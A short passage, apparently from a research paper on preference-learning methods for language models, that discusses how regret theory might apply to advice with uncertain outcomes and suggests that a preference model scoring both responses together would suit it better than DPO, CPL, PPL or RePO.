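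None of these methods uses regret theory or anticipated disappointment. Regret theory would add little for finished text with known consequences, because it predicts the same choice between two certain outcomes as ordinary reward does. It could matter for advice whose results depend on chance, such as whether to repair an old boiler or replace it before winter. An algorithm would then need to estimate the outcome of each piece of advice both if the old boiler would have failed and if it would have lasted, and apply ψ to the difference between the two outcomes in each case. DPO, CPL, PPL and RePO all score each response or segment separately, so a better starting point would be a preference model that takes both responses together, like the one in Nash learning from human feedback.
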